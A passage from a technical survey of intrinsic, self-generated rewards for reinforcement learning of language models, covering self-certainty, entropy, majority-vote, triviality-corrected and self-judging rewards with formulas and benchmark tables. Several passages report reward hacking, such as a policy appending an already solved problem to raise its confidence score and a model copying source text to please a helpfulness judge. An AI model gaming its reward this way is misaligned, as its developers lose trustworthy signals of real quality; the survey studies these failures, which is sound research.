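In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) used a reward called self-certainty and named their method Intuitor. Self-certainty measures how far the model's probabilities $p_t$ over its vocabulary $V$ at each step $t$ are from the uniform distribution $U$, averaged over the text.

$$r_{\text{SC}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{KL}(U\,\|\,p_t), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(U\,\|\,p) = -\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v \in V}\log\big(|V|\,p(v)\big)$$

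For a vocabulary of four words with probabilities 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, multiplying each probability by four gives 2.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4. The natural logarithms of these numbers are 1.03, −0.92, −0.92 and −0.92, and the negative of their average is 0.43. The flatter probabilities 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2 score only 0.05.

Prabhudesai and colleagues' method, RENT, uses the entropy of the same probabilities, with a minus sign so that lower entropy earns more:

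$$r_{\text{ent}} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H(p_t), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_{v \in V} p(v)\log p(v)$$

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning* (Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) independently proposed the same reward under the name EM-RL. Self-certainty and entropy usually, but not always, rank the same distribution as more confident.

| Probabilities of the four words | Self-certainty (higher is more confident) | Entropy (lower is more confident) |
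|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.05 | 1.33 |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.43 | 0.94 |
| 0.85, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| 0.49, 0.49, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.27 | 0.79 |

In the last row, the model divides its probability between two words and gives the others almost none. This row is the most confident of the four by self-certainty, but less confident than the row above by entropy. Self-certainty weights every word in the vocabulary equally, so in a real model, with tens of thousands of tokens, it mostly reflects how low the probabilities of the unlikely tokens are.

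Both of these rewards ignore which token the program actually picked. Another version of EM-RL uses the log-probability of the chosen tokens instead, averaged over the text:

$$r_{\text{seq}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t(y_t)$$

RLSC rewards the model with the raw probability of its whole output, $\prod_t p_t(y_t)$, which strongly favours short answers. If every token has probability 0.9, a ten-token output has a probability of 0.35 and a hundred-token output about 0.00003. When Zhao and colleagues rewarded the unaveraged log-probability, outputs quickly became shorter and accuracy fell. Averaging over tokens caused the opposite problem, because the model could raise its score by writing more.

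All of these rewards except the raw probability are averages of per-token scores, so they are dense when computed but not in training. Intuitor and RENT pass only the average for each output to GRPO, which gives every token in that output the same advantage. They therefore can't get the gain that Hao and colleagues got in dialogue by giving the reward word by word. These rewards do avoid groups of samples that all score zero. Two failed attempts at a hard problem almost never have exactly the same self-certainty, so GRPO almost always has a difference to learn from, though that difference may not reflect which attempt is closer to correct.

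Unlike BLEU, self-certainty has a useful derivative, so the model's weights can be adjusted directly to increase it. When Zhao and colleagues tried this, accuracy rose for a while and then collapsed. Training was stable when they used GRPO, in which the score only determines which of the model's own samples to reinforce. They also tried scoring outputs with a frozen copy of the starting model, as Laban and colleagues had done for summaries. After about 100 updates, the policy had learned to append a second, already solved problem to its answer, which raised its average confidence but ruined its accuracy. Scoring with the current policy prevented this in their experiment.

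### Agreement rewards

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a majority vote in place of the correct answer. The program samples several solutions to a problem, extracts the final answer from each, and treats the most frequent answer as correct. Samples that match it receive a reward of 1 and the rest receive 0, and training then proceeds as it would with real labels. TTRL stands for test-time reinforcement learning, because the model trains on the test questions without their answers.

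Suppose that four of eight samples give the answer 12, two give 15, one gives 9 and one gives 20. Because 12 wins the vote, the four samples with that answer get a reward of 1 and the others get 0. The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so the advantage is +1 for those four samples and −1 for the others. If 12 is correct, these are the same rewards that a labelled dataset would give. If 15 is correct, the update makes the two correct solutions less likely.

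*Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a softer form of voting in its method, EMPO. EMPO clusters the outputs by meaning and gives each output a reward equal to its cluster's share of the samples.

| Answer | Samples | Majority-vote reward | Advantage | EMPO reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4 | 1 | +1.00 | 0.50 | +0.96 |
| 15 | 2 | 0 | −1.00 | 0.25 | −0.58 |
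| 9 | 1 | 0 | −1.00 | 0.125 | −1.35 |
| 20 | 1 | 0 | −1.00 | 0.125 | −1.35 |

The second most common answer also loses probability, though less than rarer answers do. To limit the damage from bad votes, EMPO skips questions on which the samples disagree too much or already agree almost completely.

With clustering, answers can match without being identical. The program compares each new output with one member of every existing cluster and starts a new cluster if none matches. For mathematics, a rule-based parser is enough to recognize that 1/2 and 0.5 are equal. For free-form questions, a separate 1.5-billion-parameter language model decides whether two final answers mean the same thing. Zhang and colleagues count the method as fully unsupervised because this model only compares answers and is never given the correct one. But the comparison model's developers had trained it with supervision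 to grade answers against a reference, and EMPO's prompt presents one of the two outputs as the "ground truth answer". In an earlier attempt with a smaller comparison model, the model being trained frequently exploited the reward, so the quality of the comparison model matters.

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how voting can reinforce a common wrong answer, which earns the reward and then wins a larger share of the next vote. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that voting discards minority answers, which may be correct on complex problems.

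Individual rewards can be correct even when the majority vote is wrong, which Zuo and colleagues called a "lucky hit". On 30 very hard competition problems (AIME 2024), the vote initially found the right answer only 37% of the time, yet 92% of the individual rewards were correct. The model's wrong answers were so varied that most of them didn't match the wrong answer chosen by the vote, so they correctly earned 0.

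Even when most rewards are correct, as with that 92%, an update can push the model toward a wrong answer. Suppose all eight samples are wrong, two answer 12 and the other six each give a different answer. The vote picks 12, so six of the eight rewards are correct, or 75%. With the true label, all eight samples would have earned 0 and the problem would have produced no update. With the vote, the two samples that answered 12 get an advantage of +1.73, and the update makes that wrong answer more common. The gains on AIME more plausibly came from the problems on which the vote was right, and from general habits the model learned on them. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026) notes that the field still had no formal account of when such votes are reliable.

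### What the 2025 experiments found

Most of the original experiments used Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba. The table gives one main result for each method, as a percentage of problems solved. MATH500 is a set of 500 competition problems.

| Method | Starting model | Training questions | Test | Before | After | Same training with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intuitor | Qwen2.5-3B | 7,500 problems from MATH | MATH500 | 54.4 | 61.2 | 63.6 |
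| TTRL | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | The test questions | MATH500 | 46.7 | 83.4 | Close to TTRL |
| RENT | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | The test questions | MATH500 | 76.2 | 82.3 | Not tried |
| EMPO | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20,000 other problems | Average of five mathematics tests | 30.7 | 48.1 | 46.8 |

For EM-RL, Agarwal and colleagues reported that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model did as well as or better than models trained with 60,000 labelled examples.

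Training without labels came close to training with them in every direct comparison. This also held on some models other than Qwen. Intuitor raised OLMo-2, a model whose training data is public, from 30.2% to 37.2% on MATH problems, against 37.4% with labels. This makes it less likely that the method works only because Qwen had seen the test questions in pretraining. *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning*, a 2026 conference paper, pretrained a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch on data with such questions removed. Reducing the model's entropy directly, rather than through a reward, on a single unlabelled example still improved its reasoning.

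The size of the gains is hard to interpret because several of the starting models did badly for reasons unrelated to mathematics. In the TTRL experiments, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B initially solved 25.9% of the easiest problems in MATH500 and 22.3% of the hardest. The gap would be much larger if mathematical ability were the main limit. After training, its responses to the easiest problems fell from an average of 2,339 tokens to 624, and its accuracy on them rose to 71.2%. Accuracy on the hardest problems rose only to 39.2%. Much of the improvement probably came from learning to stop and state an answer. Zhang and colleagues used a different prompt and greedy decoding, and measured 64.8% on MATH for the same 7-billion-parameter starting model that scored 46.7% in the TTRL paper.

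EMPO's results on general knowledge questions support the same conclusion. Training with EMPO on 18,000 free-form questions raised Qwen2.5-7B from 32.1% to 50.1% on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, while training with labels raised it to 54.5%. But the starting model reached 46.8% without training when the prompt included five worked examples. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the five examples worked slightly better than EMPO (35.3% versus 34.1%).

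Prabhudesai and colleagues tested for this problem by training comparison models that were rewarded only for putting the answer in the required format. RENT usually did better, and the difference was large on AIME, where Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct went from 11.0% to 27.0% with RENT and to 15.6% with the format reward. However, RENT trained models on the same questions used to test them, except on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with separate training questions. On GSM8K, RENT beat the format reward for only three of six models, and by more than one point only for Mistral-7B.

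TTRL also trained on its test questions, but training on one benchmark improved results on the others. On one set of competition problems, single answers after training were on average more than 20 percentage points more accurate than the starting model's majority vote. Training can surpass that initial vote because the majority vote becomes more accurate as the model improves. But on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model's score fell from 29.1% to 27.7%.

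The Intuitor paper claims that rewarding confidence generalizes better than rewarding correct answers. After training on mathematics alone, Qwen2.5-3B solved 15.3% of the programming problems in LiveCodeBench, compared with 8.5% for the version trained with labelled answers and 9.3% for the untrained model. This result looks fragile. Without the KL penalty, Intuitor scored 8.1%, and in larger models the two methods scored about the same. Intuitor solved 19.0% against 20.0% for labelled answers with 7 billion parameters, and 30.0% against 29.6% with 14 billion. With the original settings, the larger models also began to answer unrelated problems after the given one, so Zhao and colleagues simplified the prompt and lowered the learning rate.

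The starting model must already have some ability at the task. Intuitor did not raise the near-zero MATH score of a base version of Meta's Llama 3.2, and EMPO failed on base versions of Llama 3. Both methods worked on Llama models that had already been trained to follow instructions.

### Later comparisons and the test on code

Zhao and colleagues compared Intuitor with a TTRL-style vote on Qwen2.5-3B, and the vote scored slightly higher on MATH500, at 63.6% to Intuitor's 61.2%. Prabhudesai and colleagues compared RENT with both methods on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Averaged over five benchmarks, RENT scored 57.7%, TTRL 55.9% and Intuitor 55.5%. RENT's lead came mainly from AIME, which has 30 questions. Training with random rewards raised the untrained model's average from about 50.2% to 52.8%, around a third of RENT's gain.

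By March 2026 the evidence was less favourable. He et al. tested confidence and agreement rewards under the same conditions and found that accuracy rose and then fell with all of them. The timing of the fall depended more on the starting model than on the choice of reward or settings. They also proved that these rewards sharpen the starting model's distribution. They found the rewards safe to use mainly when training on small sets of questions, as TTRL does.

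*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, June 2026) tested confidence rewards on programming, where labels are especially hard to produce because someone has to write thorough tests. The team, which included two of Intuitor's developers, trained on 6,753 programming problems and compared self-certainty, token entropy, average log-probability and the gap between the two most likely tokens with GRPO rewarded by real tests. They left out agreement rewards because two correct programs can look completely different, and checking whether they are equivalent generally means running them.

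On the main model, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, the confidence rewards worked only briefly. With token entropy as the reward, the model scored 16.6% on LiveCodeBench after 30 updates, above the 15.4% that GRPO with tests reached after 100, but its score then declined. With self-certainty, the score fell to 9.3% by update 200. In most runs the responses shrank from about 7,300 tokens to around 1,000 as the model dropped its reasoning, though in some they grew to the maximum length. These runs had no KL penalty, which Intuitor had used. Adding one slowed the decline under self-certainty but didn't stop it.

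Results on other models were mixed. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on an earlier and a later set of LiveCodeBench problems.

| Model | Problems | GRPO with tests | Best confidence reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 1.5B, longer responses | Earlier | 18.5 | 14.5 (gap between top two tokens) |
| Qwen3-4B | Earlier | 34.6 | 41.5 (self-certainty) |
| Qwen3-4B | Later | 26.5 | 26.3 (self-certainty) |
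| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | Earlier | 22.1 | 17.1 (gap between top two tokens) |

Jin and colleagues attribute the success on Qwen3-4B to its greater capacity. Size can't be the whole explanation, because the 7-billion-parameter coding model failed in much the same way as the smallest one. Qwen3-4B belongs to a newer generation, and better pretraining may have made its confidence a better indicator of correctness. The seven-point lead is hard to interpret, since it disappears on the later problems. On the smallest model, random rewards reached 15.2%, more than any confidence reward.

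One reason for the decline in the study was that training on self-certainty made the model more confident in its correct and incorrect programs alike. Its confidence therefore distinguished between them less well than that of the model trained with tests. Zhao and colleagues had found the opposite in mathematics, where Intuitor's confidence separated right from wrong answers better than the label-trained model's did. For code, Jin and colleagues recommend getting real tests where possible and using confidence rewards only early in training. A model trained for 50 updates on self-certainty and then 40 with tests reached 15.1%, about the same as one trained with tests throughout.

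Almost all of this evidence comes from tasks with checkable answers, even where training didn't use those answers. A partial exception is AlpacaEval, in which another language model compares responses to everyday instructions. Intuitor raised Qwen2.5-3B's win rate on it from 3.7% to 7.1%, compared with 6.9% for training with labelled mathematics answers, though both figures are low. Agreement rewards depend most directly on checkable answers, because a program has to extract an answer from each output and compare it with the others. EMPO uses a model to make the comparison, which extends the approach to short free-form answers but hardly to essays. A program can compute a confidence reward for any text, but the most predictable wording in a story or conversation is often not the best.

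## Self-generated rewards for open-ended writing

Short stories, essays and advice about changing careers can be good in many ways, and there is no single correct output. Developers therefore can't check whether training worked by looking up the answers, as they can after training a model on mathematics without answers. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026), a paper on training models to tell stories, notes that overlap metrics such as BLEU fail to capture coherence and originality. Human ratings are expensive, and raters often disagree about writing. Strong commercial models can grade text, but developers pay for every call. Training a grader requires a large set of human comparisons.

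A reward that needs none of these would be more useful for writing than for almost any other task. A bad reward is also harder to detect in writing, because researchers usually test writing rewards by having other language models score the results, and those models may give high scores for the same superficial qualities that the reward does.

### Probability rewards and the obvious word

Confidence rewards had worked in mathematics, at least for a while. In *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) tried them on writing. They fine-tuned a generalist model $\pi_b$ on good writing to get a specialist $\pi_s$. The reward for each token was its log-probability under the specialist, which stayed frozen while reinforcement learning changed another copy, the policy $\pi$.

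In any given context $s$, the policy's expected reward for the next token is

$$\mathbb{E}_{v \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s)}\big[\log \pi_s(v \mid s)\big] = \sum_{v} \pi(v \mid s)\,\log \pi_s(v \mid s)$$

The expected reward is an average of the specialist's fixed log-probabilities, weighted by the policy's own probabilities. An average can't exceed the largest number in it, so the policy gets the highest reward by always choosing the specialist's most likely token. Suppose the specialist gives three possible next words probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, whose logarithms are −0.69, −1.20 and −1.61. A policy that copies these probabilities gets an average reward of −1.03, while one that always writes the first word gets −0.69. The reward therefore trains away the variety that the specialist learned from good writing. Wang and colleagues call this triviality bias.

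Their correction, TCER, adds a second term:

$$r = \log \pi_s(v \mid s) + k\,\big(1 - \pi_s(v \mid s)\big)^{\lambda}\,\log\frac{\pi_s(v \mid s)}{\pi_b(v \mid s)}$$

The last logarithm is positive for tokens that fine-tuning made more likely and negative for those it made less likely. The factor before it shrinks the correction for tokens whose probability under the specialist is already close to 1. The constants $k$ and $\lambda$ set the size of the correction and how sharply it shrinks. The table shows the reward for four tokens, first with both constants at 1 and then with the values used in the main experiments.

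| Token | Specialist | Generalist | Plain confidence | TCER, $k=1$, $\lambda=1$ | TCER, $k=3$, $\lambda=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable | 0.9 | 0.85 | −0.105 | −0.100 | −0.104 |
| Distinctive of good writing | 0.3 | 0.05 | −1.20 | +0.05 | +1.43 |
| Equally unusual in both models | 0.3 | 0.3 | −1.20 | −1.20 | −1.20 |
| Discouraged by fine-tuning | 0.05 | 0.3 | −3.00 | −4.70 | −7.85 |

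The distinctive token now gets a higher reward than the predictable one, but the third row gets no credit. TCER rewards whatever is more common in the fine-tuning texts than in ordinary text, not originality itself, so a striking image that neither model expects still scores badly.

The averaging argument also applies to the corrected reward. Both models in the formula are frozen, so the reward is still a fixed number for each token, and with unlimited training the policy would again settle on one token in each context, though often a different one. Over 1,000 updates, Wang and colleagues observed that the policy's entropy fell more slowly than with plain confidence.

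They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on half of a collection of 20,000 writing samples, then used prompts from the other half for reinforcement learning. Language models scored the results.

| Stage | LongBench-Write (long texts) | HelloBench (open questions) | WritingBench (literature and arts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 74.7 | 72.0 | 54.0 |
| After fine-tuning | 83.1 | 73.7 | 63.1 |
| Then plain confidence | 84.5 | 79.0 | 64.6 |
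| Or TCER | 86.3 | 81.1 | 67.8 |

Plain confidence improved the scores despite its bias, presumably because training stopped well short of the optimum. TCER added 1.8 points on LongBench-Write, but the gain depends on its two constants. With both set to 1, as in the worked example, TCER scored 83.7, lower than plain confidence, and it also scored lower on five of the other eight measures. Wang and colleagues compared six settings on the same benchmarks they used for the main results, which probably overstates how well the best setting works.

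In a separate check, three language models picked out the best sentences in 10,000 outputs. These sentences scored slightly lower than the others on plain confidence (−1.11 against −1.08) but higher on TCER (−0.80 against −0.93). If the three models' choices are reliable, this is fairly direct evidence that confidence is a poor guide to good prose.

The paper claims its improvements come without external supervision, which is true only in a narrow sense. The method needs no trained grader, but it does need curated writing. Without it the specialist and the generalist would be the same model, the log-ratio would be zero, and TCER would reduce to plain confidence. Fine-tuning on that writing also produced 8.4 of the 11.6 points gained on LongBench-Write, though much less of the gain on HelloBench. During reinforcement learning, the program adds the collection's own text for each prompt to the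 eight samples in the GRPO group, which raises the average that the samples have to beat. Leaving this text out lowers the LongBench-Write score only to 85.7, so the fine-tuning matters far more. (Other methods reward the probability the model gives to a human-written text, which ties the reward to something outside the model.)

### Learning from a model's own hints

*G-Zero* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses no curated writing or ready-made prompts. One model, the proposer, invents a request and a short hint about how to answer it well. A second model, the generator, answers the request twice, once with the hint and once without. In one example from the proposer's instructions, the request is for a resignation email from someone leaving for a competitor, and the hint is to give thanks for specific experiences, keep the reason brief and offer to help with the transition.

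The reward for the proposer, called Hint-$\delta$, measures how much less likely the hint makes the generator's unassisted answer $a$ to the request $q$:

$$\delta = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{p(a_t \mid q,\, a_{<t})}{p(a_t \mid q,\, h,\, a_{<t})}$$

Here $h$ is the hint and $p$ is the probability the generator assigns to a token. If the tokens of the unassisted email have an average log-probability of −0.50 without the hint and −0.56 with it, $\delta$ is 0.06. This is about the average for writing requests in the data that Huang and colleagues kept. If the hint only describes what the generator would have written anyway, $\delta$ is close to zero, so to earn a high reward the proposer must find requests on which its hint changes the answer.

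The proposer could also exploit the reward, so the program subtracts two penalties from it. The first is 0.03 for every 100 characters in a hint beyond 200, so a 400-character hint loses 0.06, as much as a typical $\delta$ adds. The second applies to questions that closely resemble others in the same batch, and it grows with the number of similar questions.

The generator trains by direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that learns from pairs of outputs. For a chosen output $y^+$ and a rejected output $y^-$, the basic loss is

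$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Lowering the loss raises the probability of the chosen output, relative to the starting model, compared with that of the rejected one. In G-Zero the chosen output is the answer written with the hint, but the training prompt leaves the hint out. The generator thus learns to write as though it had received the advice. Huang and colleagues average the log-ratios over tokens so that long answers don't dominate, and they discard pairs in which the hinted answer is more than 2.5 times as long as the other.

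The weakness of $\delta$ is that it measures change, not improvement. A hint to write the resignation email in rhyme would also make the plain version much less likely. Huang and colleagues prove that one of the training rounds comes close to the best policy, assuming that few of the hinted answers are worse. They also keep only the half of the pairs with the lower $\delta$, partly because a very high value may mean that the hint gave away the answer. The two stages therefore conflict, since the proposer is rewarded most for pairs that the generator never trains on. In practice, the filter made little difference. The average score after one round was 34.96 with it and 34.65 without.

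| Model | Round | AlpacaEval (win rate) | AIME 2025 (problems solved) | Average of seven scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Start | 8.94 | 7.19 | 33.95 |
| | 1 | 9.07 | 11.36 | 34.96 |
| | 2 | 8.47 | 12.40 | 35.43 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Start | 24.12 | 0.42 | 42.77 |
| | 1 | 23.88 | 1.04 | 43.08 |
| | 2 | 27.86 | 0.63 | 43.90 |

On AlpacaEval, the only open-ended test here, Llama gained 3.74 points and Qwen finished slightly below where it started. Of these two results, the paper's introduction gives only Llama's. Qwen's clearest gain was in competition mathematics, even though mathematics made up less than a tenth of its training pairs. Huang and colleagues think the model learned to structure its answers on open-ended requests and carried the habit over to mathematics. That may be right, but in other experiments base Qwen models have gained a lot just from learning to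 finish and format their answers, and these results are consistent with both explanations.

### The model as its own judge

A language model can also grade an answer in words, and developers can use the grade as the reward. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known version. The model writes several answers to a prompt and then, given different instructions, judges them. *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026) explains that it scores each answer separately. The model then trains on pairs made up of the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt, and the updated model writes and judges the answers in the next round. Since the same weights do both, training could improve both abilities together.

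But the pairs reward good answers and don't directly reward good judging. To fix this, a successor called Meta-Rewarding gives the same model a third role, as a "meta-judge". According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), the meta-judge compares several of the model's judgements of an answer, and the model trains on these comparisons too.

Large developers adopted self-judgement quickly. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using the model's own feedback, combined with voting, on open-ended questions. On RewardBench, which tests whether a judge picks the better of two answers, DeepSeek-V3 scored 87.0% with a single verdict and 89.6% with a majority vote over six. Voting removes some of the random error in the verdicts, but not any bias they share.

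Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, was trained with a "self-critique rubric reward". The company's technical report, *Kimi K2*, describes the model acting as its own critic on tasks without a checkable result, such as writing a research report. The news article *Born To Be Agentic* reports that rewards for mathematics and code came from known solutions and unit tests instead. In a blog post on the technical report, Guo (2025) says that the critic graded subjective qualities only after proving its judgement on the checkable tasks. This tests the critic against an external standard, but being able to spot a wrong proof may not help it much in spotting a dull paragraph. Moonshot's headline results were for coding and tool use, so they provide little evidence of how the self-critique affected writing.

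A rubric is a list of criteria, and *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the general formula for turning one into a reward:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, s(c_k, x, y)$$

where $s$ scores the output $y$ on criterion $c_k$ and $w_k$ is the criterion's weight. A rubric for the resignation email might give 0.5 for thanking the manager for something specific, 0.3 for not criticizing the company and 0.2 for offering help. An email that meets the first and last criteria would earn 0.7. People can read the criteria and object to them, which they can't do with a single unexplained score.

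However, models are not especially good at writing the criteria. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that automatically written rubrics tend to emphasize clarity, coherence and relevance while neglecting what matters for the particular task. A fluent model meets such criteria almost every time, so the rubric no longer distinguishes between its outputs. *RARE* (2026) notes the same problem with any fixed list of criteria and reviews methods that revise the list as the outputs change.

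### Self-preference, length and inflated scores

Language-model judges can be biased towards models from their own family. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a benchmark of such judges in seven languages, compares their verdicts with human labels. It calculates how much more a judge favours a model from its own family than people do, then subtracts the same excess for six unrelated judges. The subtraction rules out the possibility that the favoured model simply writes in a way that all judges overrate. The remaining self-preference was positive for most pairs of judge and model and on most criteria.

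In self-rewarding, self-preference does harm when some candidate answers are more typical of the model than others, because the typical ones then win. This would push writing in much the same direction as triviality bias. A uniform preference for the model's own answers cancels out when every candidate comes from that model, because it raises all the scores equally. It can still distort evaluation, where the judge compares different models. Huang and colleagues, for instance, had a large Qwen model judge their trained Qwen generator on AlpacaEval.

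Judges also tend to favour longer answers. If a judge prefers the longer of two equally good answers, the chosen answers in each round of self-rewarding are longer on average than the rejected ones, and the model learns to write longer answers. The usual defences are statistical corrections, such as the length-controlled win rate now standard on AlpacaEval, and filters like the one in G-Zero.

Scores can also rise without any improvement in the text. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Tournament-GRPO* that a policy first learns the criteria that are easiest to satisfy, often stylistic ones. Once every answer in a GRPO group scores highly on these criteria, they no longer help distinguish the answers. Yang and colleagues therefore have the judge pick winners instead of assigning scores. Answers compete in pairs in a knockout tournament and earn a point for each win. With eight answers,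 each tournament takes seven matches, so running it three times takes 21, compared with 28 for matching every pair once.

Researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to write research reports, with a separate 72-billion-parameter model as the judge. Before this training, the Qwen model scored 32.1 on Deep Research Bench.

| Reward | After one pass through the data | After two |
|---|---|---|
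| One overall mark | 38.6 | 32.1 |
| Marks for each criterion | 42.8 | 41.2 |
| Marks for each criterion, combined by another algorithm (GDPO) | 40.6 | 50.7 |
| Every pair of answers compared | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| Tournament, two per match, three repeats | 52.3 | 47.8 |
| Tournament, two per match, four repeats | 46.3 | 55.0 |
| Tournament, four per match, eight repeats | 41.2 | 55.1 |

When trained on a single overall score, the model improved and then lost the entire gain. Training on comparisons worked better, but so did one of the score-based methods, so relative judgement isn't the only solution. The tournament results also vary widely with the number of repeats, in no clear pattern, and the best of ten configurations was bound to look good. The same 72-billion-parameter model judged outputs in both training and testing, so part of any gain could come from learning its preferences.

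*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), a report on a model for Indian languages, gives an especially clear example of a judge's blind spots. After the model was trained against a judge that graded helpfulness, the share of its English outputs written in the right script fell from 98.6% to 24.5%. The model often just copied the Indian-language source text. That judge too was a separate model, which suggests that separating the judge from the policy doesn't by itself prevent such failures.

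### Whether the judge should change during training

In the self-rewarding loop, the judge changes whenever the writer does, because they share weights. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization* by training Llama-3.1-8B for three rounds on its own yes-or-no verdicts about whether answers were safe. They treated GPT-5's verdicts as correct, and the starting model agreed with GPT-5 on 84.8% of its own answers. They then reversed some of the model's verdicts to test how much error the loop could tolerate.

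| Initial agreement with GPT-5 | Change in answer quality after three rounds (points) |
|---|---|
| 84.8% | +2.3 |
| 80.6% | +0.3 |
| Between 80.6% and 72.1% | −6.1 |
| 72.1% | −13.3 |
| 17.0% | −78.3 |

Zhu and colleagues repeated the experiment with a frozen judge to distinguish the harm done by wrong labels from the harm done by a changing judge. Both versions shared the first update. At 72.1% agreement, answer quality then fell by another 12.8 points in the ordinary loop and by only 0.1 with the frozen judge. In this case, then, most of the further damage came from the judge deteriorating along with the writer, and little came from the wrong labels themselves.

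The exact threshold varies with the model and the task, and safety is easier to judge than style. If people disagree about which of two stories is better, a model may never reach 80% agreement with any authority on stories. The experiment gives a reason to worry about self-rewarding for fiction, but it doesn't establish a threshold for it.

A frozen judge can teach only the distinctions it already makes. *EvoLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026) keeps the judge frozen but lets the criteria change. A single Qwen3-8B model writes both the answers and a rubric for each question, and a frozen model with 1.7 billion parameters applies the rubric. Training alternates between the two roles every 50 updates. The reward for a rubric increases with the gap it produces between the judge's scores for a better and a worse answer.

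Without human labels, these methods have to rank answers by how the model produced them. One pairs a current answer with one from 20 to 100 updates earlier and treats the newer one as better. Another has the model guess the question from an answer, then treats a reply to the guessed question as the worse answer. A third treats an answer as better if the model wrote it with the rubric in view. Pairing by age is the riskiest, because if the model has begun to get worse, training will produce rubrics that favour its newer, worse answers.

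The resulting policy averaged 69.3% on twelve benchmarks, compared with 66.7% when GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and 67.5% when an untrained Qwen3-8B did. With a leading reward model, the average was only 59.7%, even though that model ranks answers very well on standard tests. But only one of the twelve benchmarks covers open-ended writing, and the largest gain was in code. Li, Xin and colleagues found that the trained rubrics often contain expected intermediate values, so even a tiny judge only has to check for a match, but a short story has no such values. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) has a similar limitation. Its model averaged 74.8% task success when it scored its own work, compared with 73.1% when a frontier model was the judge, but only after training its rubrics against verified outcomes.

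The strongest results on writing come from *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026), which does update the judge. It uses three models. A challenger generates tasks that the solver will do badly on, the solver is trained to write answers that the judge scores highly, and the judge is trained on pairs of answers ranked without using its own scores. In half of the pairs, *J-Zero* ranks the solver's answer above the challenger's, because only the solver has been trained to answer tasks. In the other half, it ranks an answer assembled from solutions to subtasks above one the solver wrote in a single attempt.

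| Qwen3-8B-Base | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard, creative writing | EQ-Bench, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 12.9 | 1.7 | 23.9 |
| G-Zero | 18.4 | 2.2 | 24.3 |
| J-Zero | 33.5 | 3.9 | 31.3 |

J-Zero kept improving for ten rounds, while G-Zero peaked after two. (The AlpacaEval scores here aren't comparable with those in the G-Zero paper, which put the same untrained model at 8.9.)

Chu and colleagues also used Claude Opus 4.8 to check the assumed order of the pairs. It ranked the solver's answer above the challenger's 87.9% of the time at first and about 66% later. For pairs with assembled answers, it agreed with the assumed order only 21.1% of the time in the first round, so most of those labels were probably wrong, and agreement did not pass 50% until the fourth. These early errors did not ruin the judge, perhaps because the other pairs were mostly right at that stage.

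"Zero data" also understates what J-Zero starts with. Its judge starts as a reward model that other researchers had trained on a large collection of preferences. With that judge frozen, a 4-billion-parameter solver's average score on the three writing and chat tests rose from 9.6 to 16.4. Updating the judge raised the score to 20.8, so about 60% of the gain was possible without updating the judge.

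## Adding intrinsic rewards to a task reward

A known answer, a classifier or a reward model can score the output in some tasks, but the score often comes late or is nearly always zero. A developer can then let the task reward define the goal and use an intrinsic reward only to make that goal easier to learn. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning with Dense Rewards from Language Model Critic* (Cao, Shu and colleagues, 2024) treats the task reward as the real measure of performance and the intrinsic reward as a source of quick feedback.

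In the general form, each token $t$ earns a weighted sum of the two:

$$r_t = r^{\text{task}}_t + \lambda\, r^{\text{int}}_t$$

The task reward is usually zero until the last token, where it equals $R(x,y)$, the score of the whole output. The total reward for an output is therefore $R(x,y) + \lambda\sum_t r^{\text{int}}_t$. Training maximizes this total, so if the intrinsic term varies between outputs, the output with the highest total may not be the best at the task.

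### When a bonus leaves the goal unchanged

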